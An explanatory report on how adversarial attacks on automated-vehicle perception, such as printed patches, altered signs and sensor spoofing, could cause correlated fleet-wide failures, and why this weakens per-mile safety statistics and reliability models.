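# Fleet-wide failure from attacks on vehicle perception, and what it does to per-mile safety targets

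## The argument and the terms it needs

Automated vehicles are cars, taxis and trucks in which software does some or all of the driving. The software depends on sensors, and since the mid-2010s researchers have shown that people can deliberately fool it with stickers on a road sign, a printed pattern on another car or a false signal aimed at a sensor. These experiments usually involve one car, but companies run thousands of vehicles on the same software and commonly express safety as an average, such as crashes per million miles. If one trick works on every copy of the software, that average may be a poor guide to how bad the worst day could be.

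### What a perception stack does

A perception stack is the set of sensors and software that a vehicle uses to detect and classify what is around it. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on automated driving, describes perception as one of four main parts of the system. Perception picks out pedestrians, vehicles, lanes and traffic lights. Localization works out where the vehicle is, prediction estimates where other road users will go next, and planning chooses a path. A mistake in perception passes to the later parts unless something corrects it.

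Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars (Waymo, 2024). Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that lidar measures shapes and distances with laser beams, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust. Software merges these inputs over time into a description of the objects in the scene. If cameras read the signs, extra lidars give limited help against a false one. A stored map, which Waymo uses as a further input, may help more, because a map that records a stop sign gives the car some reason to expect one even where the camera misses it. Waymo also runs a separate program that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law. How much this check helps against a perception error depends on whether it uses the same mistaken description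 of the scene.

Some makers do not keep perception separate. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing single neural networks that take in raw sensor data and output steering commands. In such a car, the perception stack is the sensors plus the whole network.

### One release for a whole fleet

Human drivers differ in their habits and blind spots, but a thousand automated vehicles may all share the same ones. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company trains large models that are too big to run in a car, then trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour and installs those on board. The useful unit for studying shared weaknesses is therefore the fleet, meaning all the vehicles that run the same perception stack, whoever owns them.

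Recall filings show how completely one software release covers a fleet. In the United States, a maker that finds a safety defect in its software must report a recall to the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even when the fix is a software update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted in July, concerns 3,871 vehicles that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. Waymo said 100% of them had the defect. It began installing corrected software on 16 June and had it on every vehicle capable of driverless operation by 29 June.

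"Identical" is approximate here, because a fleet can run two software versions for a week or two while an update spreads, and it can contain more than one set of hardware. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported two recalls of 4,488 vehicles each, apparently Waymo's entire fleet. The recalls covered both the fifth and sixth generations of its driving system. These generations carry different sensors, so strictly they are two fleets, but they count as one for these two faults because both generations were affected.

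### Three kinds of perception attack

A perception attack is a deliberate change to the scene, or to the signals that reach the sensors, that makes the car's perception software detect something false or miss something real. The software runs as its makers built it, but on misleading input, and the attacker does not break into the car's computer.

One kind is the patch, a printed pattern that the attacker places on an object or a vehicle. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), a fixed pattern on one vehicle makes a nearby automated car register that vehicle as cutting into its lane, and brake. A second kind is sign alteration. Eykholt and colleagues showed in 2018 that small additions to a stop sign could make a model classify it as a speed limit sign. The third kind is sensor spoofing. In an early case from 2015, Petit and colleagues used cheap laser equipment to add nonexistent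 objects to a vehicle's lidar picture. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) recounts both results. Shen and colleagues also list the spoofing of radar and of satellite navigation. False navigation signals mislead a vehicle about its own position rather than its surroundings, so they are a borderline case under the definition.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks on signs by their effect. A hiding attack stops the recognition system from detecting a real sign, and an appearing attack makes it detect one that isn't there.

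Neither effect is itself a crash. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) separates a model-level failure, such as a wrong classification, from a system-level failure, in which the vehicle violates its safety requirements. According to Shen and colleagues, a model-level failure may not lead to a system-level one, because the missed object may be too far away to matter or the software that tracks objects from moment to moment may tolerate the missed detection.

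### Per-mile rates, risk targets and an example fleet

A per-mile rate is the number of crashes, injuries or deaths divided by the miles driven. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), for example, compares the company's crashes with those of an average human driver "over the same distance", using more than 170 million driverless miles up to December 2025. A risk target is the rate of harm below which a regulator or a company accepts a system as safe enough. How many miles it takes to show that a system meets its target is a separate statistical question. The per-mile rate is often one part of a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

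The rest of the argument uses an invented fleet of 4,000 vehicles that each drive 50,000 miles a year, for a yearly total of 200 million miles. This fleet is slightly smaller than Waymo's was in November 2026, but it drives far more. In August 2026, Waymo reported just over 200 million driverless miles in its entire history. The invented fleet's risk target is one death per 100 million miles, chosen only for easy arithmetic, which allows two deaths a year.

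### The argument in five steps

1. **Identical copies respond alike.** Tests on production cars bear on this, and so do the records of real fleets. On 18 May 2026 seven Waymo vehicles drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's report to NHTSA gives one explanation for all seven: the software put the avoidance of other hazards first, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Nobody had attacked them. But two cars never receive exactly the same input. *AdvScene* (2026) is a method for measuring how one fixed patch performs as distance, angle and surroundings change, and a patch that works on one approach may fail on another. What the copies share is a tendency to fail, which is weaker than a guarantee that all of them will.

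2. **A working attack can be reused.** The evidence here comes mostly from laboratories. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made a printed patch that caused image classifiers to report a toaster in scenes the researchers had not planned for, and they pointed out that an attacker could distribute such a patch online for others to print. Against the same fleet a second use needs no new research. Transfer is a separate matter: it means the success of an attack made for one model against a different model. An attacker who has no copy of a company's stack needs transfer to get started, because he has to practise on a substitute, and he needs it again to get from one fleet to another. Wang and colleagues found that success against one commercial car model did not generalise to the others they tested.

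3. **The attacker chooses the place and the time.** No experiment can establish how often someone will want to do this, so the support is experience from computer security and reasoning about motives. The security writer Schneier (2016), in *Class Breaks*, compares ordinary risks such as burglary, which strike different houses at different times, with floods, which strike the whole neighbourhood or nobody. He then adds that floods do not adapt to the defences people build, while attackers do, and that an attacker who finds a flaw will go on exploiting it until someone fixes it. Two terms follow from this. An attack campaign is one method used by one attacker, at one or more places, until it is stopped. The response time runs from the first use of the attack until the company has patched, rerouted or stopped the fleet.

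4. **So the failures are not independent.** Two failures are independent if learning of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Under a campaign, the first failure is strong evidence that more will follow. Engineers call the failure of several units from one shared cause a common-mode failure. *Cyber-Hurricanes and Automotive Software* (2024) makes this point about cars in particular, and names a new cyberattack on all the cars of one manufacturer among the possible causes. Probability theory supplies the models, and breakdowns such as those of robotaxis in Wuhan and San Francisco supply cases, though neither of those was an attack.

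5. **So a per-mile average can hide a large loss.** This is a matter of arithmetic, and of what standards and regulations require companies to count.

The example fleet illustrates the last step. Suppose ordinary driving causes one death a year, and there is also a 1-in-20 chance each year of an attack campaign that kills 16 people. The long-run average is 1 + 16/20 = 1.8 deaths a year, or 0.9 per 100 million miles, so the fleet meets its target. In a year with a campaign, it kills 17 people on average, or 8.5 per 100 million miles.

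The average can conceal this in two ways. First, the true figure of 0.9 does not show whether the deaths come singly or sixteen at a time, because the same 16 deaths spread over twenty years of unrelated crashes would give the same average. Second, the true figure is not known at the start, and the early record will probably understate it. The chance of five years without a campaign is 0.95 to the fifth power, about 77%, so the most likely record after a billion miles contains no campaign and gives an estimated rate near 0.5. A fleet-level risk budget would address the sixteen deaths directly by limiting the total harm, or the chance of a large loss, that a whole fleet may cause in a period.

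Few writers make the whole argument. Schneier comes closest when he says driverless cars will be much safer than human drivers "until suddenly they're not", but he is writing about computer hacking in general. *Cyber-Hurricanes and Automotive Software* covers car software but does not discuss adversarial patches or altered signs. Neither works out how a shared weakness affects a per-mile safety target. That connection is an inference, and its strength depends on the evidence that a single perception attack works repeatedly across a fleet outside a laboratory.

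### A shared weakness is not a simultaneous failure

The phrase "every vehicle at once" can mean that every vehicle has the same weakness, or that every vehicle fails at the same moment. Identical software makes a shared weakness likely, but it does not cause simultaneous failure, because a sticker on one sign affects only the cars that pass it.

Suppose the example fleet works in a single metropolitan area with 10,000 miles of road, counting each direction separately. It drives about 548,000 miles a day, so an average point on the network sees about 55 of its cars daily, or one every 26 minutes. The number of cars that pass an altered sign therefore depends on how quickly the company responds. Waymo's response times have varied widely for faults that nobody caused on purpose. When one of its vehicles met an impassable flooded road on 20 April 2026, the company made operational changes the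 same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It took longer to fix its vehicles' errors around stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 citations, the earliest from 25 September 2025, and the software fix reached the last affected vehicle on 17 November, 53 days later. At 55 cars a day, a one-day response exposes 55 passing cars to the altered sign, and a 53-day response exposes about 2,900. Most of those passes might end harmlessly, which makes the problem harder to detect, since a car that runs a stop sign on an empty street may give nobody a reason to investigate.

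For many vehicles to fail together, the attacker needs a wider reach. He could alter signs at many sites. If he altered a hundred signs on average roads, 5,500 cars a day would pass one, or nearly four a minute. That would be a serious load on any emergency service, but it is still far from 4,000 vehicles failing at one moment. He could also broadcast a false signal, such as false satellite navigation, but this would affect only receivers within range and not the company's cars in other cities. Or he could exploit a failure in a service that all the vehicles share. *Cyber-Hurricanes and Automotive Software* gives two examples, a corrupted map database and a central server that goes down. Remote staff are also a shared service. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that darkened traffic lights.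 So many Waymo vehicles sent requests for confirmation that the company's response team was overwhelmed. Enough altered signs might conceivably overwhelm a response team too.

A local fault can also affect every vehicle through the company's own precautions. Rivers reports that between 1 October and 9 November 2026, Waymo's vehicles were involved in 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes, with no collisions or injuries. California barred the company from the state's freeways, and Waymo then withdrew its whole fleet from freeways nationwide, although only a few cars had made the mistake.

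## How per-mile safety claims are calculated and tested

A target of one death per 100 million miles is useful only if someone can check whether a fleet meets it. Checking takes an enormous amount of driving because deaths are so rare per mile. The usual calculation of the miles needed relies on assumptions that hold fairly well for ordinary crashes but poorly for attacks.

### The RAND calculation

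*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Its benchmark is the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, based on 32,719 road deaths that year.

Let F be the probability of a death in any one mile, here 1.09 in 100 million. The probability of getting through a mile without one is R = 1 − F. If every mile is independent of every other, the probability of getting through n miles without a death is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. This number shrinks as the miles add up. Once it has fallen to 5%, a fleet as dangerous as the benchmark would have only a 5% chance of a death-free record, so a fleet that has one can claim with 95% confidence to be safer than that. For a confidence level C, this gives

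C = 1 − Rⁿ, and therefore n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

With C = 0.95, the numerator is about −3.0 and the denominator is about −1.09 × 10⁻⁸, which gives 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

A quick version of the formula divides 3 by the target rate. For the example fleet's target of one death per 100 million miles, that gives about 300 million death-free miles, or eighteen months of driving. Even a good fleet will often fail this test. In ordinary driving the example fleet causes 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, half the target rate. At that rate it would cause an average of 1.5 deaths over those eighteen months, with only a 22% chance of none. If one person dies, the requirement rises to about 474 million miles.

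Measuring the death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below some limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an estimate within 20% of the true rate requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the rate for human drivers. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles in 2013, so a few million miles can be enough to test a claim about them.

### What the published record shows

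Waymo has published the most detailed record of any driverless fleet. It covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company's August 2026 article gives a round figure of 200 million. The comparison with human drivers covers surface streets but not freeways.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
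|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo's cars were in roughly 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected from the benchmark, and in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected. Although 3 is a small count, chance alone can't plausibly explain the difference between 3 and 58. If the crashes are independent, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval around 3 is just under 9.

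Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to RAND's 275 million, but they don't settle the question about deaths. RAND's figure applies only to a record with no deaths, and its benchmark covers all motor vehicles on all roads in the country. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison.

Independent researchers have reached a similar result using data from fewer miles. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and bumps too minor for a person to report to the police, which left 64 driverless Waymo crashes. Per mile, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The researchers could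 not calculate rates for other companies, because federal rules require firms to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage.

Using state data, Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles carry no passenger. No passenger can be hurt on those miles, which probably lowers the injury figures a little. They can't account for most of the difference, because the injury count includes people outside the car, and a Waymo's airbags open whether or not anyone is inside.

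The unit of counting matters more for fleet-wide failure. Waymo counts how many of its vehicles were in crashes of a given severity. It can't calculate injured people per mile because the federal reports give only the worst injury in each crash. A crash that hurts six people therefore adds the same amount to the rate as one that hurts a single person.

### Four assumptions, and the trouble with pooling

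RAND's formula requires a constant failure rate and independent miles. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) points out that software updates and changing surroundings can break both assumptions. The test miles also have to resemble the miles the fleet will drive later. For instance, none of the five cities in Waymo's comparison gets much snow, so the record can't be used to predict safety in snow. The human benchmark also varies by location, from 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco to 1.95 in Phoenix.

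The fourth assumption is that the vehicles are similar enough for their miles to be added together. No single car will ever drive 275 million miles. A car in the example fleet drives 50,000 miles a year, and a year without a death shows only that its rate is below about 6,000 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit too high to be useful. Combining the miles of 4,000 such cars makes the limit 4,000 times lower. If each car had its own unrelated software, the total would still describe the fleet's average, but it would be almost no evidence about any particular car or the next thousand cars to join. The company can apply the total to each car because they all run the same perception stack.

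A company can pool its fleet's miles because the cars all run the same software, but this also gives the fleet a shared weakness. The weakness causes little trouble for ordinary crashes, because the cars meet different pedestrians at different junctions, which keeps their failures independent. An attacker who puts the same altered sign in front of many cars removes that independence.

In practice, companies also pool vehicles that are not identical. Waymo combines all its software releases, arguing that smaller groups would give weaker statistics and that researchers have long grouped several manufacturers together when studying features such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling is a fair way to measure what the company's cars have done so far, but it gives weaker support for a claim about the release now on the road. Waymo relies on a separate safety case to decide whether a release is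 ready. The mixture is also growing. In July 2026, Waymo announced that it was starting to test its sixth-generation system on a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5.

### How correlation shrinks a fleet

A short piece of sampling theory gives a rough idea of how much evidence a fleet loses when its failures are linked. Take n vehicles, and suppose the yearly number of deaths that each one causes has variance V. If the vehicles are independent, the variance of the fleet average is V/n. If every pair has a correlation of r, each pair adds some shared variation, and the variance of the average becomes V(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. A smaller fleet of fully independent vehicles would have the same variance if its size were

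n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The effective sample size is the number of independent vehicles that would estimate the failure rate as precisely as the correlated fleet does. For n vehicles whose failures have a pairwise correlation of r, it is n / (1 + (n − 1)r). With 4,000 vehicles and a correlation of 0.01, it is 4,000 / 40.99, or about 98. The 0.01 is an illustration, since nobody has measured r for a real fleet under attack.

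| Correlation r | Effective size of 4,000 vehicles | Effective size of 40,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.001 | 800 | 976 |
| 0.01 | 98 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A fleet's effective size never exceeds 1/r, where r is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.01, the limit is 100 cars, and a company that buys 36,000 more cars increases its fleet's effective size by two.

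Here r measures whether a year that is bad for one car tends to be bad for another. It rises when something that changes over time, such as a faulty software release or an attack campaign, affects many cars in the same period. Shared software alone does not make r large. If two identical cars have the same small chance of a fatal crash but their crashes depend on separate events in traffic, r is close to zero.

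Even a very small correlation between cars matters. In the example fleet, a 1-in-20 yearly chance of a campaign that kills 16 people on average corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.0017. This is too small to notice by comparing pairs of cars, but it makes the variance of the yearly death count nearly eight times what it would be if crashes were independent, and reduces the effective size of the fleet to about 517 cars.

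The formula applies to the uncertainty of an average when the vehicles have similar variances and each pair has about the same correlation. Correlations will vary in a real fleet, because two cars in one city are more likely to meet the same altered sign than two cars a thousand miles apart. The formula also can't correct RAND's calculation, which concerns a record of zero deaths, or give the probability of a year with sixteen deaths, which requires a model of shared failures. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that several such models exist, and that the difficulty is estimating the strength of the dependence when failures are so rare.

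Observing the fleet over more separate periods of time helps. Suppose a company wants to show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance of an attack campaign is below 1 in 20. RAND's formula works for years as well as miles, and with R = 0.95, the company would need 59 years without a campaign. A bigger fleet does not shorten this period, and the result holds only if the yearly chance stays the same throughout, which seems unlikely with attackers.

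### Bayesian methods and prior confidence

The other main approach is Bayesian. An assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate, and revises it as the miles come in. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives an example in which engineers test how well a car estimates its lane and see no failures in 2,000 hours. If they started by treating all rates as equally plausible, the average rate under their revised probabilities is one failure per 2,000 hours, which is a more sensible estimate than zero.

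With so few failures, though, the answer depends heavily on the assessor's prior, meaning what they believed about the car's safety before seeing the test results. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) tried a more cautious method, which they call conservative Bayesian inference. They ask the assessor for one limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, and then use the least favourable prior that fits it.

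In their main example, an assessor starts with 90% confidence that the car is very safe, or odds of 9 to 1. In the worst case, the other 10% is the probability that the car is only just more dangerous than a human driver. Reaching 95% confidence means raising the odds to 19 to 1, a factor of about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence has to raise the odds by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. RAND's figure of 275 million miles lies between the two.

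A strong prior can therefore cut the driving required by three-quarters, but only if there are good reasons for holding it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that those reasons could come from a simple backup system that engineers can verify with conventional methods, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Confidence based on ordinary testing does not automatically extend to hostile conditions, and the backup would help against a perception attack only if it detected that something was wrong.

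### When successive miles are not independent

The calculations so far treat each mile as independent of the last. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops that assumption. Its model has two unknowns: the probability that a given run of the software fails, and the probability that a run fails if the previous one did. If the second is higher than the first, failures come in clusters. For instance, a sudden change in driving conditions could cause a car to make one mistake after another.

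An assessor who allows even a small chance that test runs are correlated may have to make a much weaker safety claim. In one example, the software passes 100,000 tests without a failure. An assessor who is sure the tests are independent can claim with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.000047. An assessor who allows a 0.35% chance that they are positively correlated can claim only that it is below 0.1, a limit about 2,000 times higher.

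A record with no failures can eventually lower the assessor's confidence. Good software that fails once in 100,000 runs has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing a million runs without failing, if the runs are independent. Other software might be slightly worse than the target, with runs so strongly correlated that they all succeed or all fail together. Its chance of a million successes is almost the same as its chance of one. As the successes accumulate, this second explanation for the record becomes more likely than the first. In practice, the tests may all have been easy, or the testers may have missed some failures.

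A few failures can help support a safety claim because they rule out perfect correlation. Salako and Zhao applied this to automated vehicles with a target of one fatal event per 100 million miles. After some failures, confidence in meeting the target could again rise towards certainty, but this required much more driving, and even more if the failures were consecutive.

These are deliberately worst cases, and an assessor can rule them out with good evidence that the tests were varied and realistic. The paper also covers successive runs of software, not different vehicles in the same week, so its numbers do not apply directly to a fleet. But its warning does apply to pooled mileage, because many trouble-free miles may mean either that the cars are safe or that they all drove in easy conditions.

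### When the failure rate depends on conditions

*Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025) relaxes the assumption that the accident rate is constant. It divides driving into conditions, such as motorway or city and sun or snow, and gives each its own probability of an accident per mile. A car's overall probability is the average over conditions, weighted by how often the car drives in each. The fleet's shared data improve the estimate for every condition, while each car tracks its own mix of conditions.

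Popov's worked example is deliberately artificial, with five cars, five conditions and accident rates far higher than real ones. All the cars begin with an expected rate of about 2.3 accidents per 1,000 miles, and each then drives 100 miles without an accident. One car spends 45 of those miles in the most dangerous condition. Its expected rate rises to about 3.0 when estimated from its own data alone, or 2.6 when estimated from the fleet's, because its mileage suggests that it often drives in dangerous conditions. An average over the fleet would hide this increase, and Popov warns that individual cars may breach a safety claim that the fleet as a whole appears to meet.

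Popov looked for real accident data detailed enough to test the method and found none in the American, British or German databases he examined. He also assumed that evidence about one condition reveals nothing about the others. He admits this may be hard to justify, since a single software fault could cause accidents in several conditions.

### Why software updates weaken old evidence

Companies keep changing the software whose safety they are measuring. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, put this first among the limits of RAND-style calculations. He writes that every software update, perhaps weekly, "potentially invalidates previous experience". He adds that every change in the surroundings can do the same, and that safety involves more than an average failure rate.

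Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more test miles an updated version needs when the assessor doubts that it is as safe as the old one. If the old version has driven 69 million death-free miles, just enough for its claim, and the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs another 19 million death-free miles. At 80%, it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version's 69 million because the strong initial confidence applied only to the old version.

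The example fleet would need 35 days to drive 19 million miles and 310 days to drive 170 million. If updates arrive every week or two, each one will be replaced long before the fleet has driven enough miles to demonstrate its safety. Most updates are surely small and many are improvements, so discarding all earlier evidence after each one would be excessive. But if the earlier evidence still counts, the safety claim depends much more on how well the company tests each release before installing it than on the total mileage.

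A change of season raises a similar problem. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a car that has a winter driving record and is about to drive in summer. It uses weather statistics, traffic measurements and expert judgement to decide how much of the record still counts. This is reasonable for rain and poor light, which have long and fairly stable histories, but there is no such history for an attacker's plans.

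### Why attack-free miles are poor evidence about attacks

Popov does not discuss attacks, but his approach shows clearly why ordinary mileage is so little help with them. Treat the presence of an attack as one more driving condition. Let a be the share of miles on which a car meets an attack, p₀ the probability of a death on an ordinary mile, and p₁ the probability on a mile with an attack. The overall probability is then

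(1 − a)p₀ + a p₁.

Miles without an attack improve the estimate of p₀ and show that a has been small so far. If the conditions are assessed separately, as in Popov's model, these miles do not change the estimate of p₁.

In the earlier example of a hundred altered signs, 5,500 cars pass one in a day. Counting each pass as a mile, that is less than 0.003% of the year's driving. If one pass in a thousand kills someone, 5 or 6 people die, while the target allows only two deaths in the whole year. If one pass in a million kills someone, probably nobody dies. A record of 200 million miles without an attack is equally likely under either rate, so it can't show which is correct.

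Driving records provide a little evidence about how a fleet would handle attacks. Cars regularly encounter dirty, faded or graffiti-covered signs, and a fleet that copes with them has shown some tolerance of damaged signs. But an attacker can search for a pattern that fools the perception system, which ordinary wear would produce only by chance. The records may also include attacks that nobody noticed because they did no harm.

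A company also cannot rely on *a* staying small. Salako and Zhao stress that test cases must occur with the same probability as in real use, but nobody knows that probability for attacks. It may also jump overnight if someone publishes a method that works.

Testers can estimate p₁ by deliberately attacking the cars under controlled conditions and counting those passes separately. This requires much less testing than measuring the rate of deaths on ordinary roads. By RAND's formula, about 3,000 independent passes without a dangerous failure would show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a thousand passes ends in such a failure. That result would apply only to the attack and software release tested.

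## Probability models of shared weakness and deliberate attack

Staged tests can measure how a car behaves under attack. Applying the results to a fleet also requires a model of how failures occur together, and most of the available models come from other fields. Designers of nuclear reactors and aircraft have long installed two or three copies of critical equipment, but they found that one cause can disable every copy. One cause can also disable all the sensors on a single car.

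### Backup channels that fail together

Suppose a car has two channels for detecting obstacles, each with its own sensor and software, and each channel misses an obstacle with probability 0.0001. If the misses are independent, both channels miss with probability 0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001, or one in 100 million.

The beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, allows for shared causes in the simplest possible way. It splits the failure rate λ of each channel into two parts,

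λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ,

where β is the share of a channel's failures that come from a cause common to all the channels. If β is 5%, the probability that both channels miss is

0.05 × 0.0001 + (0.95 × 0.0001)² ≈ 0.000005,

or one in 200,000. That is 500 times the figure for independent channels, and nearly all of it comes from the first term. A third channel would not reduce that term, because in this model a shared cause always defeats every channel.

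The difficulty is choosing β. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of university lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, describes how to estimate it from expert judgement, checklists or failure records. The best-known checklist, in the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, IEC 61508, has 37 questions. The score gives a β between 0.5% and 5% for the units that process signals, or between 1% and 10% for sensors. The slides report complaints that many questions are ambiguous, that the scores look arbitrary, and that fixing one or two weaknesses does not change the result.

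They also separate the root cause of a shared failure from its coupling factor, which is what the units have in common that exposes them all to that cause. Their examples include shared design, hardware, software, maintenance staff, procedures and location. Two cars in one fleet share most of these factors, and two cars that pass the same altered sign also share the location.

An attacker fits less easily into this scheme. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) sorts root causes into hardware faults, human errors, and stresses from inside or outside the plant. The human errors are mistakes by operators, maintenance crews and designers. None of these causes involves someone deliberately looking for the coupling factor, as an attacker would.

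The beta-factor model is also too crude for a fleet, because an altered sign does not make every car fail. The binomial failure rate model, from 1977, comes closer. It assumes that shocks arrive at random times and that each exposed unit then fails with some probability below 1. An attack campaign is like such a shock, except that its timing isn't random and it may last for days.

### Can different sensors make tiny failure rates testable?

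The most ambitious use of independence in this field comes from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) takes the human death rate as about one per million hours of driving and argues that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer, or one death per billion hours. Showing this by driving would take about 30 billion miles, a much larger obstacle of the same kind as in the RAND calculation.

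Their way round it, for the sensing part of the problem, is to build three sub-systems that rely on different technologies and let the majority decide whether a situation is dangerous. A sub-system can make two kinds of serious error. It can miss a danger, or it can report a "ghost", a danger that isn't there. Let p be the highest probability of either error in any sub-system. Perfect independence is too much to ask for, so the authors require only that two sub-systems make the same kind of error together at most c times as often as independent ones would:

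P(both err) ≤ c × P(first errs) × P(second errs).

The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three sub-systems are wrong. The three sub-systems form three pairs, so the probability of a majority miss is at most 3cp². The same limit applies to ghosts, so the total is at most 6cp². If p is one in 100,000, this limit is 6c in 10 billion, which is below one in a billion as long as c is less than about 1.7. Engineers can therefore test each sub-system on roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion.

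Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues justify such a small c by pointing out that different conditions affect different sensors. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while stray metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog impairs both cameras and lidar, but the camera tends to miss objects, while the lidar may report ghost objects because its beams reflect off droplets. These errors differ, so they don't produce a wrong majority.

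These are good reasons to expect c to be far smaller than for three identical cameras. But the tests that the method makes practical cover each sub-system separately, so they can't measure how often two of them err together. If 5% of misses came from a shared cause, as in the earlier example, the shared misses alone would have a probability of one in 2 million, 500 times the target, and c would be about 5,000. To stay within the target, no more than one miss in 10,000 could be shared, which is a hundredth of the lowest β that the IEC checklist gives for sensors. Measuring such a small share directly would again take the billion hours, so the case for a small c rests on physics and engineering judgement.

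That judgement concerns weather and metal objects, so an attacker who targets two kinds of sensor undermines it. Suppose a car meets such an attack in one hour out of every million, and the attack fools the camera half the time and, independently, the lidar half the time. Both sensors then fail in a quarter of the attacks, or one hour in 4 million, which is 250 times the target. Each sensor's error rate rises only from 10 to 10.5 per million hours, which would be very hard to detect by testing the sensors one at a time.

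In this example, the camera and the lidar err independently during an attack, but their errors are strongly correlated over a year of driving because both become likely in the same rare hours. Using separate technologies keeps c small only if the conditions that make one sensor fail are largely unrelated to those that make the other fail, and an attacker can create both sets of conditions at once.

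Using different types of sensor still makes an attacker's task harder. If a printed pattern fools only the camera, the other sensors can outvote it on whether a pedestrian is in the road, so the attacker would need a second technique that works on the same object at the same moment. This protection is weakest for the text on signs, which only the cameras can read.

### Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

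In the 1970s and 1980s, software engineers tried a similar approach called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program without talking to each other, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The teams' mistakes were supposed to be independent.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why they usually won't be. For each possible input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs that such teams might write that would fail on x. Some inputs are easy, with θ(x) near zero, and others are hard. For any one input, two randomly chosen programs both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs that arrive in use, this becomes

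P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + (variance of θ).

The first term is the probability that the programs fail together if their failures are independent. The second is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so programs can fail together more often than independence would imply, even if the teams never communicate and share no training.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, where the two conditions are equally common. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability (0.16 + 0.36)/2 = 0.26, compared with 0.25 if they were independent.

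With reliable software the gap is much wider. In their main example, nearly 99% of inputs cause no failures in any program, and the hardest inputs, one in 100,000, cause failures in 10% of programs. The average program fails about twice in 10,000 runs. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would bring the failure probability below one in a billion. Because some inputs are harder than others, it takes seventeen. One can calculate from the same figures that two versions fail together on about 6 inputs in a million, around 145 times as often as independent versions would.

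Voting can even increase the chance of failure. If 60% of programs fail on some input, a majority of three randomly chosen programs will fail on it 65% of the time, so a single program would be the better choice for that input.

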